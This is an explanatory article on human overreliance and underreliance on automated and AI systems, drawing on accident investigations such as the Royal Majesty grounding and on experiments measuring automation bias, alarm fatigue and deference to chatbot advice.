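# Overtrust and undertrust in automated and AI systems

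## What appropriate reliance means and how to measure it

Overtrust and undertrust are mismatches between how much a person trusts a machine and how well the machine does its job. People who overtrust a system may follow it when it is wrong or stop checking it, while people who undertrust it may ignore it when it is right. Reliance is appropriate when people act on a system's output where it is right and disregard it where it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, so researchers measure how close a group of people comes, and the result depends a good deal on the measure they use.

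The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a standard case of overtrust. The ship left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston on June 9, 1995. About 52 minutes out, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The receiver chirped quietly for a second and displayed two abbreviations, SOL and DR, on a screen about three inches high. No officer noticed. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. On the night of June 10, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard were hurt, but damage and lost revenue totaled about $7 million.

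The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plot could not reveal a GPS error. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm did not sound. On the last watch, the second officer falsely told the master that he had seen a buoy. He later testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, but he did not act on either report.

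*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, states that the crew failed to detect the error for more than 34 hours. It lists the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first among the probable causes. The list also includes the cruise line's failure to train its officers, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw.

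### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

It helps to distinguish trust from reliance. The officers' high opinion of the GPS was trust, and their use of it to navigate was reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later researchers still use, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a machine or another person. Reliance is acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it.

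Lee and See place trust within a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which any step may fail to lead to the next. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do with a system they trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Trust can therefore change without a change in reliance, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

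The field still describes reliance behaviour with terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. *Abuse* is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who work with it. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

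Parts of the Royal Majesty story fit the fourth term, abuse, better than the second, misuse. The cruise line had configured the GPS receiver to fall back on dead reckoning automatically. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot's manufacturer did not know about the fallback, and its designers had expected a GPS receiver to send only satellite positions. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training on the ship, with no simulator, checklist or exam, before he stood watch alone. An investigator who looked only for misuse would blame the second officer and leave these problems in place for the next one.

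### One level of trust for an uneven system

The ship's GPS had been accurate and dependable for the roughly three years the ship had been in service, so high trust in it was reasonable. Lee and See supply three terms that describe what was wrong with that trust on June 9 more precisely than "too much".

*Calibration* is the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability. Trust above capability is overtrust, and trust below it is undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust"). *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a system gets 99% of one kind of case right and 50% of another, but a user's confidence in it varies only between 80% and 85%, the user's trust has poor resolution, even if their average confidence matches the system's average accuracy. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment.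 With high functional specificity, a person trusts one mode or function more than another. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in the system's capability as they happen, including changes caused by the situation.

In these terms, the officers were well calibrated over three years but badly calibrated on the voyage when the receiver changed mode. Their trust lacked temporal specificity because it did not drop after the change, even though the display showed the new mode the whole time.

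Lee and See also distinguish three bases of trust. *Performance* is what the system does, including its track record. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. The officers' trust seems to have rested almost wholly on performance. On process, the NTSB thought they probably did not know the limits of the alarm they depended on. As for purpose, the manufacturer had designed the receiver in the mid-to-late 1980s as a stand-alone device, when dead reckoning was common and the satellite network was incomplete. A fallback with a small label on the screen is sensible for an instrument that a navigator reads directly, but much less so for one that feeds an autopilot. A person can use a good track record to estimate how often a system fails under familiar conditions, but can learn very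 little from it about new kinds of failure, and needs some understanding of process to anticipate those.

A single overall level of trust is even harder to justify for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and ran 18 models on them repeatedly. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently, across repeats and across the variants in a family.

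Some of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that errs 3% of the time has several chances to err within each family. The prompts were also selected to be hard. Each seed prompt was included only if at least one of five models answered it incorrectly, so the scores do not estimate error rates in everyday use. The distribution of errors is more useful for understanding trust. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. Someone who has seen a model do well on text and is equally confident in it on images will probably overtrust it there, even if that confidence is right on average.

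A user can learn that lesson because the difference between a picture and a paragraph is visible, but other unevenness is not. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on material that included rewordings of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in their original wording. This share was 8% for the steadiest model and 82% for the least steady. The median model also solved 64% of the problems it had failed when they were worded some other way. It is hard to see how a user could learn which rewordings will cause errors, so better-tuned trust does not help much with this kind of error, but checking the answer does.

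### The two-answer test

To find out whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice, most researchers now have each person answer a question, see the system's answer, and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies from 2018 onwards that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and report that 20 of them used this procedure. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether a person who was right after seeing correct advice had followed it or already knew the answer.

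The test yields two measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. Both use only cases where either the person or the AI was right at first and the other was wrong.

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

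A worked example shows what they add. Take 200 yes-or-no cases. The person and the AI are both right in 120, only the person is right in 20, only the AI is right in 40, and neither is right in 20. Alone, then, the person scores 140 out of 200, or 70%, and the AI scores 160, or 80%. Assume that people change their answers only where the two differ, which leaves 60 cases in play. Final accuracy is then

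(120 + 40 × RAIR + 20 × RSR) / 200.

| How the person treats the advice | RAIR | RSR | Final agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Overrides it often | 60% | 70% | 85% | 79% |
| Overrides it selectively | 90% | 75% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Judges every case correctly | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

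The person in the third row catches the AI's mistake in 14 of the 20 cases where it could be caught, but also rejects right advice in 16 of 40 cases. Overriding the AI saves 14 cases and loses 16, so this person does slightly worse than if they had followed it blindly. The person in the fourth row saves 15 cases and loses only 4, and so does better than either the human or the AI alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

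Where the two differ in this example, the AI is right twice as often as the person. Overriding the AI is therefore more accurate than always following it only if RSR is more than double the share of good advice that the person rejects. The person would need an RSR above 80% if their RAIR is 60%, but only above 20% if it is 90%. This threshold shifts with the mix of cases, so no particular RAIR or RSR counts as good. Neither number means much without the other, because anyone can get a RAIR of 100% by always accepting the AI's advice, or an RSR of 100% by always rejecting it.

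Accuracy alone does not show these differences. A person with a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 100% would score 80%, the same as the blind follower. Training the blind follower to check the AI's advice would not help this person, who needs to accept correct advice more often. Agreement rates are even less informative. In this example, a person who agrees with the AI in 85% of final answers could have an accuracy anywhere from 65% to 85%, depending on which 30 answers they changed. Even so, accuracy was the most common measure in the review (16 of the 22 studies), and eight studies reported agreement rates.

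Reliance rates also depend on which cases a study divides by. In an older scheme that Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, every wrong final answer after wrong advice counts as overreliance, even if the person was wrong before seeing the advice. In the third row, the AI was wrong in 40 cases and the person finished with the same wrong answer in 26 of them, so the overreliance rate under this view is 65%. Counting only the cases where the person started out right lowers the rate to 30%. Underreliance rises from 10% when measured against all the right advice to 40% when measured against only the right advice that the person needed. A third scheme, the dominance view, labels a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "beneficial over-reliance", while the other two count it as a success. None of these schemes is wrong, but figures from different schemes can't be compared with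 each other.

RAIR and RSR also have gaps. They leave out the 20 cases where both the person and the AI were wrong, in which the AI's agreement may well make a person more confident in a mistake. They suit tasks with one correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that measures for generative AI, whose output often has no single right version, remain largely unexplored. The test may also overstate how carefully people rely on AI, because it makes them answer before seeing the advice, which is one of the remedies for overreliance. Most users see the AI's answer straight away and may rely on it less carefully.

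### Where measurements mislead

Questionnaires take the least effort to run, but their results are the easiest to misread. People report how much they trust a system, or how confident or satisfied they feel. Their answers can measure attitudes well, but they do not show whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis give the example of someone who rates a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

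Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), as reported by Lee and See, gave people a questionnaire on their general tendency towards complacency (checking automation too rarely) and then had them monitor an automated system. Contrary to expectation, when the system's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust, and they say the idea needs further study. The result is a good reason not to select or approve monitors by questionnaire, though a single condition in a single experiment cannot establish that complacent people make better monitors.

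That experiment used a different measure from the two-answer test, and that measure is often the only one available for jobs that consist of watching a system. Nobody on the bridge of the Royal Majesty formed their own first answer about where the ship was, so there was nothing to compare with the GPS. In such jobs, researchers can measure how often people check the system against an independent source and what share of its failures they catch.

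Catch rates are hard to estimate for good systems because those systems seldom fail. A system that errs in 3% of cases makes about ten errors in 330. If a reviewer catches three of the ten, the catch rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%, so the reviewer may be missing nearly all the errors or catching most of them. The RSR of 70% in the worked example above has the same problem. It is based on 14 of 20 cases, and its interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the data can't distinguish it from the 75% in the next row.

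Testers can measure how often a reviewer catches errors by planting known ones, without waiting for thousands of real cases. If the reviewer catches 30 out of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 21% to 40%. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the system really makes, and someone has to remove them before they do damage. If they are too frequent, people will notice that the system has become unreliable and watch it more closely than usual, which inflates the result. A few planted errors a week over several months probably give a more accurate figure than a hundred in one afternoon.

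Finally, in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers (people recruited online for small paid tasks). Seven of the studies used a simulated AI, and in close to half the task had no connection with the participants' expertise. Testing novices limits what RSR can measure, because it counts cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, and novices have few such cases and little knowledge to help them judge those. Professionals might do considerably better, or they might reject more good advice, and these studies give little basis for saying which. Experience alone did not protect the Royal Majesty, whose master had been at sea for 32 years. A hospital or shipping line that wants to know how its staff rely on a system will have to test those staff on that system, with the tasks they do at work.

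## Recognising and explaining overreliance

A low catch rate shows that people miss a system's errors, but not why. They may have stopped looking at the evidence, or looked at it and followed the system anyway. For years psychologists studied these as two separate problems, complacency among people who monitor machines and automation bias among people who take advice from them.

### Complacency

Complacency starts when several tasks compete for a person's attention and a machine handles one of them. Checking the machine takes time from the other tasks and usually finds nothing wrong, so the person checks less often and spends the time where it visibly helps. Nothing shows them that they are checking too rarely until they miss a failure. If each fault stays on a display for ten seconds, someone who checks every ten seconds will see every fault, while someone who checks every 40 seconds will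 see about one in four.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, demonstrated the effect with 40 people in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the varying one. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

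People did well when they had nothing else to do, so boredom with the display can't be the whole explanation. The constant condition also included people whose routine was always unreliable, which suggests that a steady record encourages complacency even when that record is poor. Changes in reliability presumably make people pay attention again.

A missed failure does not prove complacency. People with other work to do should check a reliable machine less often, and even a sensible schedule of checks will miss some failures. Whether they check too rarely depends on how often the machine fails, how long a failure stays visible and how much harm a miss would do. An investigator therefore needs a record of people's checks as well as their misses, and has to ask what each check could have revealed. On the Royal Majesty, for example, plotting the ship's position more often would not have revealed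 the failure.

### Automation bias

Without an automated aid, an operator scans the instruments, forms a view and acts. With one, the operator may instead wait for an alert before acting and assume that all is well when there is none. An operator who relies on the aid in this way misses the problems it misses (omission errors) and follows its wrong recommendations (commission errors).

In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 students. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

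The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, they got more events right overall:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
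| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students avoid about 11 errors but led them to make about six new ones. If they had kept responding at these rates, the aid would have stopped reducing their total errors once it was wrong on about a fifth of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, but in a cockpit or a hospital, six new errors could easily do more harm than the 11 avoided ones would have done.

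The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they put the figure at 81%. They still relied on it too much, which a trust questionnaire would have missed. Robinette and colleagues found something similar in a 2016 evacuation experiment with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed a robot guide, although half had just watched it navigate badly. Skitka's students made more errors of both kinds if they felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility, though a correlation can't show which came first.

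Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In their account, the two overlap because both depend on attention. A complacent person monitoring an automated process gives it too little attention, while a biased decision-maker gives too little to evidence that could contradict the machine. The person, the situation and the machine all affect the outcome, and they interact over time. For example, each unchecked output that turns out fine may make the next check feel less necessary.

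Attention explains commission errors well when an operator never looks at the gauge, or looks without taking in what it shows. It explains them less well when the operator reads the gauge correctly but trusts the machine instead, which is more a failure of judgment. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is right if "prevent" means eliminate, but Skitka found in a second experiment that students who had learned about the two kinds of error made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, against 3.84 for those given the usual instructions. Their omission errors did not change.

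### Chatbots that are wrong on purpose

Chatbot users often have nothing at hand to check an answer against, whereas pilots can check a cockpit aid against a nearby dial. Chatbots also answer questions on almost any subject and give reasons for their answers.

In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that took some thought. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and confidently explain the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and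 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% overstates the harm, because many people fall for the tempting answer even without the chatbot. The drop in accuracy is the better measure. Assuming the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people ignored it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they used it.

Still, access to this chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%. On these figures, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than 36% of the time. Confidence rose by 11.7 points, roughly twice as much as accuracy, and did not fall significantly among people who got more faulty answers. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Neither time pressure nor payment with feedback eliminated it across their three experiments, which involved 1,372 people.

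In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a different decision, whether to answer at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got almost all of these questions wrong. Participants could query it live in the first experiment. After about a tenth of those requests failed, the later experiments used its recorded answers. In Study 4, the advice appeared without participants asking for it.

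| Study | Participants | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

The percentages for Studies 2 to 4 cover only participants who were not paid for accuracy. Only Study 2 asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, which may have encouraged guessing and lowered its first figure. Average confidence in Study 2 was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

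The fall in correct answers is more worrying than the fall in "I don't know". Correct answers fell by about two-thirds, so people must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. If the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge with wrong answers, the number of correct answers would have stayed the same. In the two-answer test, the fall would correspond to an RSR of roughly one third for the group.

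Other participants in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they thought they were more likely right than wrong. With AI advice, they declined to answer only 2% to 8% of the time. This suggests that the participants who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer also believed the AI, rather than just copying it. Their belief was understandable, since a chatbot is right more often than not on most questions people ask, but nothing warned them that it was weak on minor film details. Newer models often got these questions right, though all three that Marcoccia and colleagues tried failed on the hardest one.

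Both sets of experiments show that people defer to a chatbot when it is wrong. Because the researchers set the chatbot's error rate themselves, the results do not show how often this hurts people in ordinary use. That depends on how often the chatbot is wrong when its user would have been right.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with more than 420 people on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception, using the AI's natural errors rather than planted ones. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of items, so always following the AI would have lowered accuracy by at most about nine points compared with always picking the better answer. On a subset of items where the AI was least confident, other participants saw its two most likely answers with explanations. Accuracy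 rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted right answers. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. However, these participants were not experts on the questions and had few right answers to abandon.

### Professionals

Because experts know more, they are more likely to give up a correct judgement when they defer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI. The AI was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 consultations (7%), an expert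 who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. In 29, an expert who had been wrong alone gave a correct estimate with the AI. On average, the experts' estimates still moved closer to the truth.

These results are compatible, because an estimate can improve by 20 points without crossing the threshold, or cross it by moving only two points. The difference between 38 and 29 could also easily be due to chance. No group made the estimates twice without the AI, so some of the 38 reversals may be experts changing their minds about borderline images. Under time pressure, reversals were no more frequent, but the experts relied on the AI more and the wrong estimates were further off. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less.

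In an older study, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to read, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. These percentages can't be compared with the 7% in pathology, which is a share of all consultations, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. The same hospital staff could produce both results, even though the mammogram figures seem far more alarming.

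Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) gave tasks to 758 management consultants, some of whom had GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those who used it worked faster and produced better work. On a business case that the researchers had designed so that the model would get it wrong, about 84% of consultants without GPT-4 reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The "frontier" in the title is the uneven line between tasks that an AI does well and tasks that look similar but that it does badly. The study tested a model from early 2023, and current models might well solve that case. The frontier has moved since then, so last year's experience is a poor guide to where it is now.

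### Accidents, court filings and code

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The US Defense Science Board (2005) described the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned in training to trust the software. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile on just one sortie in 4,500, half of its missile reports would have been false.

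After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist Hawley (2017), explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired, downing a Navy jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

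In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at a phone. It also faulted Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and lacking adequate ways to counter their complacency. Courts have begun to divide blame in a similar way. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death involving a distracted driver using its Autopilot system.

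Lawyers have made commission errors in court filings. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. Like the hourly plot on the Royal Majesty, this check relied on the source it was supposed to test. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court decisions dealing with invented material.

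An invented case is easy to look up, but insecure code usually runs just as well as secure code, so a programmer who checks only that the code works will miss many vulnerabilities. The security company Veracode reported in 2025 that code from more than 100 language models contained a known type of vulnerability in 45% of tests, though it had chosen the tasks because such flaws were possible.

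## Recognising and explaining underreliance

Underreliance, or disuse, often starts with false alarms. Even an accurate alarm will usually be wrong if the fault it detects is rare enough. Suppose that a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and that an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
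|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only about 1 alarm in 51 signals a real fault, so ignoring any given alarm is right about 98% of the time. But a person who ignores every alarm will miss all the faults that nothing else reveals.

Whether to answer the alarm depends on how serious a fault is. If each response takes five minutes, answering every alarm takes about 425 hours, or 4.3 hours per fault found. That time is well spent if the fault is a stopped heart, but excessive if it is a jammed printer. When the alarms all sound alike, it makes sense to answer either all of them or none. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that many people instead answer roughly the share they expect to be true. With this alarm, that would mean answering one in 51 and catching about two of the 100 faults. Detecting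 the last 1% of faults would barely raise the share of alarms that are true, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about half.

### The cry-wolf effect in the field

The cry-wolf effect occurs when false alarms lead people to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Frequent false alarms create the conditions for it in hospitals. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the monitors at 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by hand and found that 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 were fatal. Some of these incidents involved alarms that were switched off, badly set or out of earshot, rather than alarms that staff ignored.

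Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that they responded to alarms more slowly when many alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but nurses with more alarms may simply have been busier. In a larger study in 2017, the same group found that only about 0.5% of alarms needed action. Nurses typically took around ten minutes to respond, but just over one minute when an alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm. They had evidently learned which alarms mattered, which would not have been visible in an average response time.

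Outside hospitals the evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that US tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false warnings. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. However, Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 mid-air conflict alerts from US air traffic control centres, 45% of them false, and found no cry-wolf effect. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond and no more likely to ignore true ones. They had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded. A likely reason for the difference is that controllers can see the traffic for themselves, while a family at home can't easily tell whether a tornado is coming.

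### Aversion and appreciation

People have reason to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, but they can also lose confidence in a forecasting model that outperforms the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments with about 2,400 people. In three of them, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students had done, and in the other two they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Before the real task, some saw practice results from a statistical model, some from a person, some from both and some from neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's.

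The human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the MBA task, and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Of the people who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% saw the model do better. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

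Participants who had expected more of the MBA model were right to lose some confidence in it. It was off by about 23 percentiles on average, and in the first experiment it would have earned them $1.78 of a possible $10. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with themselves, because their own forecasts would have earned them $1.38. High expectations may make the disappointment worse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army research report, describes students who were about to look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 photographs and expected an automated aid to make 14 errors and a human helper 46.

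Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They used the two-answer test, but with numerical estimates. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The weight a person gave the advice was

(second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

so someone who moved halfway towards the advice gave it a weight of 50%.

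| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, they expected people to prefer human advice.

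The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the advice experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier experiments who had seen no results also chose the model more often than the human. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves.

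Expertise also reduced reliance. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The effect of task type is less clear. In older studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, but the attraction experiment shows that a subjective topic does not by itself make people reject an algorithm's advice.

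"Appreciation" is also relative. The advice in the table was the average of many people's guesses, which should normally get a weight above 50%. Participants who thought it came from an algorithm still gave it too little weight, so they underrelied on it, though less than the other participants did.

Whether people overrely or underrely on an aid can depend on whether they see its answer before or after giving their own. In the soldier-spotting task, students who saw the aid's answer first were wrong on 27% of the images that the aid got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as more overreliance than underreliance. In a separate study, students answered first, saw the aid's answer afterwards and then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were,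 81% chose their own answers. Some students in these experiments felt that a reward should reflect their own work, a preference about fairness that better information about the aid would not change.

Professionals may also combine good advice poorly with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although two readings of the same scan tend to share mistakes.

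### Recent measurements

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right on 42.8% of these questions before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. They missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an AI's right one, and replaced 1.7% of their right answers with wrong ones.

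Both figures are low partly because teams were usually unsure when they were wrong. They missed 1.1% of chances to correct a wrong answer they were unsure of, compared with 16.9% when they were confident. If one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer, teams missed 64.5% of chances, though this covers only 31 cases. The 1.7% similarly includes many cases in which at least one AI supported the team. When neither did, teams gave up 12.9% of their right answers. The case counts in this breakdown add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study, so the percentages are approximate.

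In another part of the game, an AI could answer without asking its team, and the team could mute it. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of mutings came later than the ideal moment and 18% came too early, with the early ones further from the ideal. Muted AIs still gave advice on the other questions, so a team could reject an AI's judgment about when to answer and keep using its knowledge.

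In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt cases in which the creditor asked to win because the defendant had not responded. Half the reviews used an AI that checked each legal requirement and cited the case file. Students with the AI were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. They followed some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but gained more from the right ones. This is expected from an AI that was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Because the study compared separate groups, it can't show who changed their mind, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

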